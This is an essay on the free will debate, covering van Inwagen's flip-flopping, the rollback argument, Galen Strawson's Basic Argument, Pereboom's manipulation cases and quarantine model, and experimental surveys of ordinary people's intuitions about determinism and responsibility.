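It is odd that Henry's neglect of a cat should tell us anything about physics. Physicists and philosophers disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and only some interpretations are deterministic. In *Resisting the Epistemic Argument for Compatibilism*, Patrick Todd and Brian Rabern call this the problem of evidential mismatch and describe two ways a libertarian might deal with it. One is to believe that God chose the laws of nature so that people could be free. This may appeal to some libertarians, since about half of those in a survey of philosophers were theists, compared with about 15% of all respondents. The other is to deny that deterministic physics would make human behaviour deterministic. A libertarian who does so needs only a conclusion about human behaviour, and people's experience of making decisions is more plausibly evidence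 about that than about physics.

Van Inwagen admits that science might one day give compelling reasons to believe in determinism. He wrote in 1983 that he would then become a compatibilist, keeping his belief in free will and responsibility and giving up the transfer principle. He had accepted the principle because it seemed to him a truth of reason, but he thought that "*a priori* convictions are as corrigible as any others".

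Fischer calls this "metaphysical flip-flopping". He also thinks libertarians who refuse to flip-flop are in trouble, because their belief that people are responsible would "hang on a thread". Suppose physicists discovered that the laws of nature carry probabilities of 100%, not 99% as they had estimated. These libertarians would have to conclude that Jones, who spent a week planning to poison his uncle, didn't deserve blame after all. A libertarian can reply that the discovery would mean Jones had only one possible future, when he had seemed to have several. But it is hard to see how a 1% chance of sparing his uncle could have given him control he would otherwise lack.

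Randolph Clarke has pointed out that wanting responsibility to be safe from such discoveries does not by itself favour compatibilism, since it could equally lead someone to revise their idea of what responsibility is. Fischer takes up this objection in *Replies*.

Rejecting the transfer principle if determinism were discovered to be true would protect van Inwagen's belief in responsibility, but Fischer thinks this flip-flopping is bad reasoning. Whether the world is deterministic seems to have nothing to do with whether powerlessness transfers from one fact to another. If there would be a good reason to reject the principle after the discovery, there must be one now, and van Inwagen should already be a compatibilist.

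Van Inwagen could answer that he would be keeping the belief he is surest of. Suppose he is 99% sure that people are responsible and 90% sure that responsibility is incompatible with determinism, and treats the two beliefs as independent. If he learns that determinism is true, at least one of them must be false. Before the discovery, the chance that only the belief in incompatibilism was false was 0.10 × 0.99, or 9.9%, and the chance that only the belief in responsibility was false was 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.9%. His confidence in incompatibilism should therefore fall to about 8%, while his confidence in responsibility should fall only to about 91%. Until he learned that determinism was true, he had only a 10% doubt about incompatibilism and no reason to increase it.

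Todd and Rabern draw a parallel with an atheist who argues that God does not exist because God's existence is incompatible with evil, and evil obviously exists. If she discovered that God exists, she would still believe that there had been evil and would conclude that her argument had gone wrong somewhere, even if she couldn't say where. That doesn't make it irrational for her to accept the argument now.

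Fischer considers this kind of answer too, and asks what entitles van Inwagen to be so much surer of responsibility than of his principles. Van Inwagen thinks belief in free will could be refuted, since he says he would give it up if he learned that Martian devices in our brains cause all our decisions. Fischer also believes that the consequence argument works without the transfer principle. If so, van Inwagen would have to doubt that the past is beyond our control or that the laws are, and he has called the claim about laws "hardly more than a tautology". In the example above, a libertarian who was 99.9% sure of incompatibilism should give up belief in responsibility instead.

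Helen Steward (2025), in *Strawsonian Optimism for Libertarians*, defends flip-flopping from what may be a safer starting point. She thinks that action itself is incompatible with determinism, because to act is to settle something that was not already settled. She is surest that there are agents, who do things, and this is easier to be sure of than whether anyone deserves blame. If physicists proved determinism, she would keep her belief in agents and accept that agency is compatible with determinism. She acknowledges that whether responsibility is also compatible with it would be a further question.

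Van Inwagen's position is consistent, but it depends on a confidence in responsibility that he has not justified. The strength of people's moral convictions does not justify that confidence, because a sceptic will say people would be just as convinced if nobody deserved blame. The position also gives some support to Strawson. If van Inwagen would go on blaming Jones after a proof of determinism, his confidence that Jones is to blame can't rest on a belief that determinism is false.

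### Replaying a choice

Even if determinism is false, libertarians have to explain how anybody can control an undetermined choice. Van Inwagen's rollback argument illustrates this difficulty. Alice is torn between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth. God then repeatedly returns the universe to exactly the state it was in shortly before her decision and lets it run again. In the passage that Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays, and has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after a thousand.

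Anyone who watched the totals settle like this would think that the result of the next replay was a matter of chance. Alice's original decision did not differ from the replays in any relevant way, so it too seems to have been a matter of chance, and not up to her. Van Inwagen doubts that it would help to say that Alice herself, and not only events inside her, caused the decision, since the replays could come out the same.

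Alexander Pruss (2022) objects that van Inwagen's replays of Alice's choice must have some result. If none of the other possible results would be evidence that Alice had control, the mixed result can't be evidence that she lacked it. Pruss is right about evidence, but van Inwagen doesn't need the replays as evidence. They illustrate what we already knew, that if Alice's choice was undetermined, nothing about her beforehand settled which way it would go.

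Laura Ekstrom, a libertarian, replies that the argument confuses two meanings of "chance". An event may be a matter of chance because its probability beforehand was less than 1, or because it happened without any purpose. Undetermined choices are chancy in the first sense, but assuming that this rules out free will begs the question. A purposeless event would not be a free choice, but Alice told the truth on purpose and for a reason, and if she had lied, she would also have done so on purpose and for a reason.

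In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Seth Shabo answers with a case that doesn't depend on the word "chance". Clara is deciding whether to accept a bet by turning a key. Scientists have hidden a device in her head that works half the time. When it works, it scrambles her deliberation and uses quantum randomness to make either choice equally likely. When it fails, her own deliberation happens to leave the same even odds. If the device works and Clara turns the key, her choice is no more up to her than the colour of a light that comes on at random. Shabo asks what makes the choice up to her when the device fails. She then acts for her own reasons, but she had reasons on both sides, and it's still unclear what gave her control over which she acted on.

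Ekstrom has shown that an undetermined choice need not be like a twitch or a roll of the dice. But compatibilists think people can act on purpose and for reasons in a deterministic world too. Ekstrom's distinction doesn't explain what extra control Alice gets if she might have lied with everything up to that moment exactly the same, and a libertarian has to explain that.

Van Inwagen is sure that people have free will, so he believes there must be a mistake in the rollback argument, but he can't find it. In 1983 he described himself as choosing "the puzzling", an undetermined choice that is somehow under a person's control, over "the inconceivable", free will in a deterministic world. A hard incompatibilist accepts that the first is puzzling and the second inconceivable, and concludes that nobody has free will.

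## The sceptical case against basic desert

Free will sceptics can accept nearly everything that compatibilists say about how people blame. They can agree that Jones, who spent a week planning to poison his uncle, was responding to reasons, and that Smith, whose tumour sent him into a rage, was not. But they deny that this difference makes Jones deserve anything. Similarly, heralds could once say exactly who counted as noble from real facts about ancestry, but those facts didn't show that nobles deserved their privileges.

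According to *Singling Out the Agent*, the philosopher Bruce Waller makes this kind of charge against compatibilists in general. He thinks they work within a system of moral responsibility, identifying what separates people who count as responsible from people who don't, and take for granted that the responsible ones deserve punishment. Even if he is right, the assumption may still be true, so sceptics need arguments that it is false.

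### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, thinks that nobody could be responsible in the strongest sense. Strawson's *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) explains this sense through the story of heaven and hell. If people had "true" moral responsibility, it would at least make sense to suppose that some of them could justly suffer in hell while others enjoyed heaven. Plenty of atheists have believed in this kind of responsibility. What he calls the Basic Argument against it runs roughly as follows:

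1. When people act for a reason, what they do results from how they are mentally, including their values and desires.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are mentally, at least in some respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. They could make such a choice only in the light of values and preferences they already had.
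5. To be truly responsible for the choice, they must also have chosen those earlier values, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Suppose Jones decided at twenty that kindness was holding him back, and trained himself to be ruthless. He has then partly shaped his own character. But he chose ruthlessness because he already admired ruthless people, and we can eventually trace that admiration back to his genes and early childhood. Strawson agrees that people can change themselves, but denies that they can do it in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for the result.

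Indeterminism doesn't make people more responsible. If Jones's admiration came partly from a random event in his brain, he is no more responsible for it than for his genes. The libertarian Robert Kane suggests that people make themselves who they are through difficult choices, such as those between duty and desire, in which the outcome of their effort is undetermined. Strawson asks why someone whose effort happens to succeed isn't merely lucky. A self that stands apart from a person's character and has the final say wouldn't solve the problem, since it too would decide as it does because of how it is, or partly by chance.

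None of the argument's steps depends on physics or on how human brains work. If the argument succeeds, ultimate responsibility is impossible for people in every world, and no scientific discovery could change that. It also follows that when Henry's friend asks whether he was ill, she can't be finding out whether he is ultimately responsible for her cat's death, since he couldn't be, ill or not.

Compatibilists do best to reject step 2. People can have many abilities without having created whatever gave rise to them. A child who speaks no English can become fluent in it, for example. Perhaps control over one's actions also develops from things one didn't control, and an adult who has it is answerable for how he uses it. Strawson would say that this gives Jones a kind of responsibility, but not the kind that could make it just for him to suffer. In his view, punishing people for their actions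 is exactly as just as punishing them for the colour of their hair. Yet Jones would have put the poison away if his uncle had changed his will, whereas hair colour doesn't respond to reasons. Strawson needs to explain why this difference is irrelevant to justice.

Strawson supports step 2 partly by appealing to ordinary thought. He says that people vaguely feel answerable for their characters, and that philosophers such as Kant and Sartre claimed we create or choose them. But he also describes someone about to spend her last ten pounds on a cake when she meets a person collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. The choice seems entirely up to her, and it would still seem so if she accepted the Basic Argument. Strawson admits that people strongly tend to think that being fully aware of such a choice is enough for responsibility, whatever formed their characters, though he considers this a mistake.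 If people do think this way, it is doubtful that the responsibility they believe in requires them to have created themselves.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom's book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* gives a version of his best-known argument against compatibilism, which describes four ways in which a Professor Plum might come to kill a Ms White for selfish reasons (summarised in Caruso 2014). The argument doesn't assume that people must create themselves.

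| Case | Source of Plum's selfish reasoning | Does anyone else intend the killing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, making his reasoning more selfish | Yes |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | Yes |
| 3 | His community trained him strictly before he was able to resist | No |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world | No |

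Plum's reasoning and the brain processes behind it are the same in all four cases. He is often but not always selfish, and he can usually control his behaviour for moral reasons. The desire he acts on is not irresistible, and he wants to act on it. He would have spared White if his reasons had been different in certain ways. Pereboom chose these details so that Plum meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed, including reasons-responsiveness and Wallace's powers of reflective self-control.

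Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. It shouldn't matter whether the neuroscientists acted a few seconds before the decision or decades earlier, or whether Plum's selfishness came from programming or from training that he couldn't resist. It shouldn't even matter that somebody planned the killing, since Plum would seem no more responsible if a machine that arose by chance had affected his brain in the same way. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case.

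In Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, the button in Case 1 doesn't make the killing irresistible, because Plum's decision is still sensitive to circumstances. The neuroscientists can add at most 15 units of selfishness, which they calculate will be just enough to make him kill White. If he had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16, and he would have let her live. But the neuroscientists know that in the actual circumstances he will kill her.

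The four cases concern determinism, so Pereboom needs other arguments against libertarians. He argues that if an undetermined choice results only from events inside a person, nothing about the person settles which way it goes. Van Inwagen raised a similar difficulty by replaying Alice's decision. Agent causation, the idea that a person and not only events inside the person causes a choice, might provide enough control, but Pereboom thinks it doesn't fit our best physical theories. His scepticism is less sweeping than Galen Strawson's because it leaves open that people in a world with different physics could deserve blame.

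### Blaming Plum anyway

Compatibilists who take a "hard line" reply that Plum is responsible even in Case 1, or at least that he may be. Harry Frankfurt is the clearest example. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for the choices it leads to. His reason is that circumstances beyond our control shape everybody.

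Michael McKenna offers a less startling version, which De Marco and Cyr describe in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024). He starts from Case 4, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to say Plum isn't responsible. If the cases don't differ in any way that matters, that person should be equally undecided about Case 1.

Pereboom answers that there are two ways of being undecided. Someone who considers the matter closed will become undecided about Case 1 too, but someone who is still inquiring should let a new example influence her, and Case 1 may change her mind. That is fair, but she could equally let Case 4 change her mind about Case 1. If the cases are alike, she should judge them the same way, and which judgement she should adopt depends on which she has better reason to trust. Pereboom says that his argument is "not rationally coercive"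 and that a compatibilist who doesn't share his intuitions isn't irrational.

Two cases by Alfred Mele make the hard line more difficult to defend. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but had misgivings about it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted in his cruelty, and he now kills for pleasure. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists replace her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, reflects on it, sees no good reason not to, and kills him that afternoon. Many people would blame Chuck but not Sally.

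Defenders of the hard line point out that new parents and religious converts sometimes also change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change, and we still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards. But a convert usually keeps some old values by which to judge the new ones, whereas the psychologists erased the values Sally would have needed to do this. Some compatibilists therefore say that victims of manipulation are responsible but less to blame, because it is harder for them to do the right thing.

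### How manipulation might differ from ordinary causes

A "soft-line" reply accepts that Plum isn't responsible in at least one of the first three cases, and identifies something that manipulation does to him but ordinary determinism doesn't. John Martin Fischer gives this reply to Case 1, but not to Case 2, because he thinks Plum's reasoning in Case 1 is not fully his own. Pereboom objects that brief outside influences affect people's reasoning all the time. A bad smell can make someone judge others more harshly, and news that the home team has lost can make him meaner, yet we don't conclude that his reasoning isn't his own.

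Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, compares Case 1 with an example by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and produces the movements needed to carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but many philosophers deny that he moved it, because whether it moved was up to somebody else. Buckareff thinks the neuroscientists take over Plum's deliberation in a similar way. Plum sets out to make up his mind, but they guide the process to the result they want. Buckareff concludes that Plum doesn't decide to kill White, so we can't infer anything from Plum's case about people who do make decisions.

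This seems to overstate what the neuroscientists do. They make Plum more selfish, but he still has to weigh his reasons, and a pay rise would have led him to a different decision. Buckareff's explanation also depends on the intentions of the people who interfere. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changed her values overnight. If Natalie isn't to blame for killing her neighbour, it can't be because she was carrying out somebody else's plan.

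A compatibilist can explain both Sally and Natalie by saying that the changes bypassed their capacities for judging and revising their values. This explanation doesn't cover Mele's case of Ernie. Diana, a goddess who knows everything about her deterministic world, creates a fertilised egg in a woman called Mary because she knows that it will grow into Ernie, who will do what Diana wants thirty years later. Diana can't have bypassed Ernie's capacities, because he didn't exist yet. De Marco and Cyr report that the main worry about soft-line replies is that an opponent can probably invent a victim who meets whatever condition a compatibilist proposes.

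Compatibilists don't have to give the same reply to every case. They can say that Sally isn't responsible because the psychologists destroyed her values, and that Ernie is responsible because he grew up, learned and made decisions as other people do. Buckareff finds the hard line attractive for cases of indirect manipulation. Diana never interfered with Ernie after he was born, and her knowing how he would turn out took no ability away from him, though it does sound odd to blame him for doing exactly what she planned. It would be harder to say that Plum in Case 1 was free of interference and lost no ability, so the soft line is more attractive there.

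Mele has also described manipulation without determinism. In a variant of one of his examples, psychologists change a kind woman called Paru much as they changed Sally, but it remains open until the last moment whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint. She kills the first, and she still doesn't seem blameworthy. So Pereboom may be wrong to suppose that determinism is what excuses Plum. This helps compatibilists but isn't obviously bad for scepticism, since a sceptic can say that factors beyond people's control undermine desert whether or not they determine the outcome.

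### What sceptics would keep

Pereboom thinks that even if nobody deserves blame, Henry's friend still has plenty to say to him about her cat. She can ask Henry why he broke his promise and whether he thinks it was right, hoping that he will recognise a fault and try to correct it. Pereboom justifies this kind of blame as a way to protect possible victims, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character.

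These aims would preserve many distinctions people already draw. If Henry infected the cat with a virus he didn't know he carried, he has no fault to correct. Reasoning with Smith won't remove his tumour, but it might persuade Jones. Pereboom therefore keeps reasons-responsiveness as the most important condition for blame, but he thinks it shows who can benefit from a moral conversation rather than who deserves to suffer.

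He would give up resentment and indignation, at least where they involve the belief that someone deserves blame in the basic sense. He recommends replacing them with moral protest, along with disappointment, sorrow and concern for the wrongdoer, which he thinks can be just as effective and less likely to provoke a hostile response. He keeps fury for emergencies such as self-defence, because it is an emotion "we share with bears and wolves" and requires no belief about desert.

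Pereboom also accepts the less obvious loss of some claims about what people ought to do. He thinks it is unfair to say that a violent husband ought to have held back if determinism means that the husband could not have. He would still call the violence wrong, meaning roughly that it was bad enough to justify protest, and would recommend that the husband stop. Similarly, friends could commit themselves to helping each other without thinking of this as an obligation.

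Without basic desert, retributive punishment would have to end. For dangerous criminals, Pereboom proposes a model based on quarantine. The state may quarantine people who carry a deadly disease to protect others, even if the carriers did nothing to deserve it, provided that it does them no more harm than necessary and tries to cure them. It could detain violent offenders on the same terms, in much better conditions than most prisons offer, and might monitor people who commit minor crimes instead of detaining them.

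Deterrence is also compatible with scepticism, but Pereboom is wary of relying on it because it could justify excessive sentences or even framing an innocent person. Sceptics may still need it. If Jones killed his uncle only for his money and is unlikely to kill again, there is little reason to quarantine him, but letting him go might encourage others to kill for an inheritance.

Much of what we observe when people blame and excuse one another could therefore survive if nobody believed in basic desert. People in a society of sceptics would still ask the same questions about accidents, threats and illness. But their society would look different from ours in some ways, such as having milder prisons and fewer people who wanted Jones to suffer for its own sake.

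### Is basic desert too demanding or too vague?

Some compatibilists complain that sceptics make their task easy by choosing an extreme kind of desert. Hardly anyone thinks that Henry deserves eternal torment in hell for neglecting a cat, and most people would think that too harsh even for Jones, but this doesn't show that Jones deserves nothing. Others complain that the idea of desert is unclear. McKenna once wrote that he had "no clear sense" of what people in this debate meant by it. Pereboom's definition excludes justifications that appeal to good consequences or to an agreement, but it doesn't specify what a wrongdoer deserves, or why.

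Caruso and Morris (2016), in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, try to meet both complaints by replacing eternal torment with the test of the all-knowing judge, who might treat a wrongdoer only slightly worse after death, purely as payback. This test is much less extreme, and clearer. But a compatibilist might think that Jones deserves his family's resentment and still see no point in making him suffer after his death. She would count as a sceptic about desert under this test, even though she thinks resentment is the right response to what he did, whether or not it does any good.

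Caruso and Morris doubt that anyone can deserve resentment without deserving punishment, since open blame often hurts. But something can hurt without being a punishment. An honest review may upset a novelist even though the critic isn't trying to make him suffer. A compatibilist could say the same about telling Jones what he has done. She would then have to explain what Jones deserves beyond an accurate description of his conduct, which sceptics are also willing to give him.

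Compatibilists and sceptics sometimes disagree mainly about words. Morris notes that Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, ties responsibility to whether reward and punishment have good consequences. Dennett acknowledges that a sceptic who shared this moral outlook would differ from him only in terminology. But compatibilists who think that Jones deserves resentment even when it does no good disagree with Pereboom about more than terminology.

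In *The Free Will Debate and Basic Desert*, McKenna (2019) argues that the dispute about free will could continue without basic desert. Pereboom's own remarks about obligation support this claim. People who had never thought that anyone deserved to suffer could still ask whether Henry was able to feed the cat, and whether it was fair to expect him to.

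## What ordinary people and courts take responsibility to require

Henry's friend blames him for her cat's death without considering determinism, so we can't infer from her blame what she would think if she did consider it. Philosophers used to make claims about what ordinary people think without surveying them. Robert Kane wrote that most people start out as "natural incompatibilists" and that clever philosophers have to talk them out of it. Susan Wolf said that her compatibilist theory fitted the whole range of people's intuitions about responsibility. Since 2005, researchers have described deterministic worlds to people who have never studied the subject and asked them about responsibility in those worlds.

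### Jeremy, Jill and the twins

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, asked students to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. In 2150, twenty years before a man called Jeremy Hall is born, the computer predicts that he will rob a bank at six o'clock on 26 January 2195. The computer is always right, and Jeremy robs the bank as predicted. The researchers avoided the word "determinism" because many people in their earlier surveys took it to mean the opposite of free will. Most of the students thought such a computer was impossible, so the researchers told them to suppose that it existed and asked whether Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. Other students read that he saved a child from a fire or went jogging.

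The students may have been thinking about prediction rather than causes, but two other scenarios leave out the computer. *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006) describes a universe that restarts repeatedly with the same conditions and laws. Each time, a woman called Jill decides to steal the same necklace. In the other scenario, people's genes and upbringing completely cause their beliefs and values. Fred grows up in a selfish family and his identical twin, Barney, in a kind one. Each finds a wallet containing $1,000, thinks about what to do and acts on his values, so Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it.

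Most students gave compatibilist answers to all three scenarios:

| What the person does | Students who said the person acted of their own free will | Students who said the person was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | Not asked |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% |
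| Barney returns the wallet | 76% | 64% |

The students were all at Florida State University and had never taken a college philosophy course. Only 14 to 22 answered each question about Jeremy, and about 35 answered each question about the twins, so a few different answers could have changed a percentage a lot. But the four researchers got similar results in several pilot surveys, and they had no shared interest in the outcome, since two were compatibilists and two were incompatibilists.

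Another pilot survey described someone whose brain had been manipulated to make him deliberate and act in a certain way. Almost everyone said he was neither free nor responsible. If larger surveys confirmed this, it would be awkward for Derk Pereboom, whose argument about Professor Plum assumes that manipulation and ordinary determinism don't differ in any important way. Most people seem to think there is an important difference, though they may be wrong.

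### Abstract questions and particular crimes

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got very different answers by asking a more general question. They told undergraduates at the University of Utah about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. If John decides to have French fries in Universe A, the past made that decision inevitable. Universe B is similar except that nothing completely causes human decisions. Over 90% of the students thought our universe was more like Universe B.

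Some students then had to say whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and wants to be with his secretary. He sets up a device that burns down his house while he is away, killing his wife and three children. Of these students, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible.

Bill can't be responsible if nobody in his universe can be. Different students answered the two questions, but Nichols and Knobe assigned them at random, so the groups should have been much alike. If they were, at least 58% of the students would have said both that Bill is responsible and that nobody can be, since 72% held Bill responsible and only 14% thought that anybody could be. The students may partly have lost track of the determinism in a long story, because when the researchers used a single sentence in which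 Bill stabs his family, only 50% gave the compatibilist answer, though that is still far more than 14%. The researchers also explained the conflict to another 19 students and asked which judgement they would keep. Ten chose the claim that nobody in Universe A is responsible, and nine chose the claim that Bill is.

*Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, a survey of the field by Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), reports the same pattern outside the United States. When researchers asked the general question in four places, most people in each gave the incompatibilist answer: 75% in the United States, 72% in India, 68% in Colombia and 63% in Hong Kong. In a separate study, researchers described a crime like Bill's to people in 20 countries, who generally blamed the criminal and thought he should be punished. Incompatibilists can therefore cite the answers to the general question, and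 compatibilists the answers about the crime, unless one side can show that the answers against its view are mistakes.

### Does emotion distort people's judgements?

Nichols and Knobe suspected that people have an incompatibilist theory but are too angry with Bill to apply it. To test this, they compared two offenders who arouse different amounts of anger. Mark cheats on his taxes, and Bill, in this version, stalks and rapes a stranger. Each has committed his crime before. When the story took place in Universe A, 23% of students said that Mark could be fully responsible and 64% said that Bill could be. In Universe B, the figures were 89% and 95%. Determinism therefore affected students' judgments of the tax cheat much more than their judgments of the rapist.

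Anger probably isn't the main reason people give compatibilist answers, although it can affect blame. In an earlier experiment that Nichols and Knobe describe, people who had just watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager judged careless people in unrelated stories more harshly. But nobody is angry with Jeremy for going jogging, and 79% of students said that he did so of his own free will. In *Moral responsibility and free will*, Feltz and Cova (2014) combined the results of 30 studies, 19 of them unpublished, and found that people's emotional reactions had only a small effect on their answers. Florian Cova and others had already found that patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotion also held particular wrongdoers responsible in a deterministic universe.

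Even a large effect wouldn't prove that emotion was distorting people's judgements. If P. F. Strawson was right about resentment, someone who feels nothing about Bill's crime may understand it less well than someone who is horrified. Nichols and Knobe recognise this, but point out that it doesn't explain why most students excused Mark in Universe A and not in Universe B. That is a good point about tax evasion, but it doesn't help explain why 60% of students blamed Fred, who did something no worse than tax evasion.

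### Do people understand determinism?

Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray think many incompatibilist answers come from a misunderstanding. In their view, people who hear that the past completely causes everything often conclude that what anyone wants or decides makes no difference to what happens. Compatibilists agree that nobody would be free if wants and decisions made no difference, so someone who pictures Universe A this way and denies that people there are responsible isn't disagreeing with compatibilists.

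Inarimori and colleagues report that Nahmias and Murray asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "what a person wants has no effect on what they end up doing". The more strongly people agreed, the less freedom and responsibility they attributed, with a correlation of about −0.73. People also mistakenly agreed more often after reading a general description than after reading about a particular person, which would help explain why the two kinds of question get different answers.

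A correlation doesn't show which belief came first. David Rose and Shaun Nichols suggested that participants first judge that nobody in Universe A is free and then infer that decisions there have no effect, and their statistical analysis favoured this order. Murray and Nahmias replied with an experiment in which they rewrote the scenarios to make it clear that people's decisions still matter in a deterministic universe. Fewer participants then made the mistake, and more attributed freedom and responsibility. This is better evidence than either statistical analysis that the misunderstanding causes some incompatibilist answers, though probably not all. One of the statements they used to detect the misunderstanding was that a person in Universe A "has no control over what they do", and an incompatibilist who understands determinism might agree with it.

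Other researchers think compatibilist answers come from the opposite misunderstanding, that people still assume the future is open after reading that it isn't. In 2020, Thomas Nadelhoffer and others asked how likely Jeremy was to do something other than what the supercomputer had predicted. The right answer is zero. In their scenarios about a particular person, 79% of people gave compatibilist answers, but only 27% gave one and also said the chance was zero.

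This is less damaging to compatibilists than it looks, because most of the people who got the chance right were compatibilists. Only 21% of all participants didn't give a compatibilist answer. Even if every one of them put the chance at zero, compatibilists would still make up 27 out of every 48 people who did so, or 56%. These results show that many people who give compatibilist answers haven't fully accepted the scenario, but not that people become incompatibilists once they accept it.

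In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* (Nadelhoffer, Murray and Murry, 2023), nearly everyone seems to misunderstand some part of a deterministic scenario. Of 377 people, 358 correctly answered a simple question about whether earlier events completely cause everything in Universe A. Those 358 were split into three groups, and each group saw four statements that the researchers considered inconsistent with the scenario. In one group, 67% agreed with at least one statement implying that John, a person in Universe A, might have decided not to have French fries. In another, 98% agreed with at least one implying that people's minds have no effect on what they do, and in the third, 95% agreed with at least one implying that events are fated.

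This test was demanding, since even slight agreement with one of the four statements counted as a failure. It also counted as a mistake something many compatibilists believe, that John could have decided against the fries even though his decision was completely caused. Compatibilists who think Wilson was able to leave his lawn alone on Wednesday, whatever had happened on Monday, would agree with that. So it is not surprising that people who agreed with this group of statements also tended to give compatibilist answers. But the many people who thought that decisions have no effect are harder to defend.

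Adam Feltz and Melissa Millan raised the related worry that some people will attribute free will to anyone, however a story describes them. Many of their participants said that a man called John murdered his wife freely, even though God's knowledge had made it impossible for him not to. James Andow and Florian Cova found that these participants usually still thought John's own state of mind had led him to kill her. When the story explicitly ruled this out, most people denied that he was free or responsible. Compatibilists would hope for this result, since it suggests that people care whether someone's reasons led to the act, not whether the person could have avoided it.

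### Conflicting intuitions or no idea at all?

Joshua Knobe thinks researchers are too quick to treat odd answers as mistakes. In his blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), he points out that people don't misunderstand determinism in general. They say a computer's output would still depend on its data and code in a deterministic universe, but a person's actions would not depend on her beliefs and values. They also think someone in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist one. Knobe concludes that they hold an extreme form of incompatibilism, on which determinism would destroy ordinary self-control as well as responsibility. He thinks they also have compatibilist intuitions, and that free will puzzles philosophers because they share both sets of intuitions.

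Samuel Murray, replying to the post, thinks there may be no ordinary concept of determinism for these surveys to measure. In his research with Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis, a fair number of people agreed both that someone would do something "no matter what" and that there was a slight chance he would choose not to. Knobe thinks these people have two real intuitions that conflict, while Murray thinks they don't know what they are talking about. Neither claimed to know what evidence would settle the matter.

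Murray's explanation fits the inconsistent answers at least as well, but confusion alone does not easily explain the difference between people and computers. Someone who didn't know what determinism meant would have no reason to think it threatened people more than computers. Perhaps people have no clear concept of determinism but have a strong sense that human choices are special, and the description of Universe A conflicts with that sense.

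### The wish to blame

When Nahmias and his colleagues asked whether Jeremy could have chosen differently, 67% of students said he could have chosen not to rob the bank. But only 38% said he could have chosen not to save the child, and 43% said he could have chosen not to go jogging. The computer and the laws of nature were the same in all three cases. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, take this as a sign that people adjust their views about determinism so they can hold wrongdoers responsible.

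Clark and colleagues ran seven studies to test this. In one, people were more likely to say that determinism is compatible with free will than that free will is compatible with determinism, though these are the same claim. The order mattered only when the descriptions had moral significance. In another study, people became less compatibilist after reading an argument that moral responsibility could survive without free will, as if they no longer needed compatibilism to protect moral responsibility. Believers in immaterial souls were especially likely to say that souls are compatible with scientific determinism, which suggests people tend to call determinism compatible with whatever they already believe in.

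Clark and colleagues also reply that most of the experiments that found little effect of emotion compared a very bad act with a less bad one, and people may want to hold the wrongdoer responsible in both cases. But then it's odd that so few students blamed Mark for cheating on his taxes in Universe A. The wish to blame also can't explain why people think Jeremy jogs freely, although a more general wish to believe in free will might. On balance, motives seem to influence people's answers quite a lot, and so to weaken any argument that treats those answers as expert testimony about what free will is.

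### A concept that depends on which world is ours

Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols noticed in 2008 that researchers who found compatibilist answers tended to set their stories in our own world, as with Jeremy, who lives in our future, while those who found incompatibilist answers used an imaginary world, such as Bill's Universe A. Roskies and Nichols described a deterministic universe to two groups of people, telling one group that it was ours and the other that it was a different universe. The first group attributed significantly more freedom and responsibility.

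This would make sense if people's concept of free will had a condition built into it. If our world is indeterministic, free will requires indeterminism, and people in a deterministic world don't have it. But if our world is deterministic, free will doesn't require indeterminism, and the capacities that compatibilists describe are enough. Latham (2019) sets this out in a table in *The Conceptual Impossibility of Free Will Error Theory*, assuming that people in deterministic worlds have the capacities compatibilists ask for and that people in indeterministic worlds have those libertarians ask for.

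| | Do people in an indeterministic world have free will? | Do people in a deterministic world have free will? |
|---|---|---|
| If our world is indeterministic | Yes | No |
| If our world is deterministic | Yes | Yes |

Most people think that our world is indeterministic, so they normally judge by the upper row and say that nobody in an imaginary deterministic world is free. If they learned that our own world was deterministic, they would move to the lower row and count themselves as free. Someone with this concept would be applying it to new information rather than abandoning a principle, although the change resembles van Inwagen's flip-flopping.

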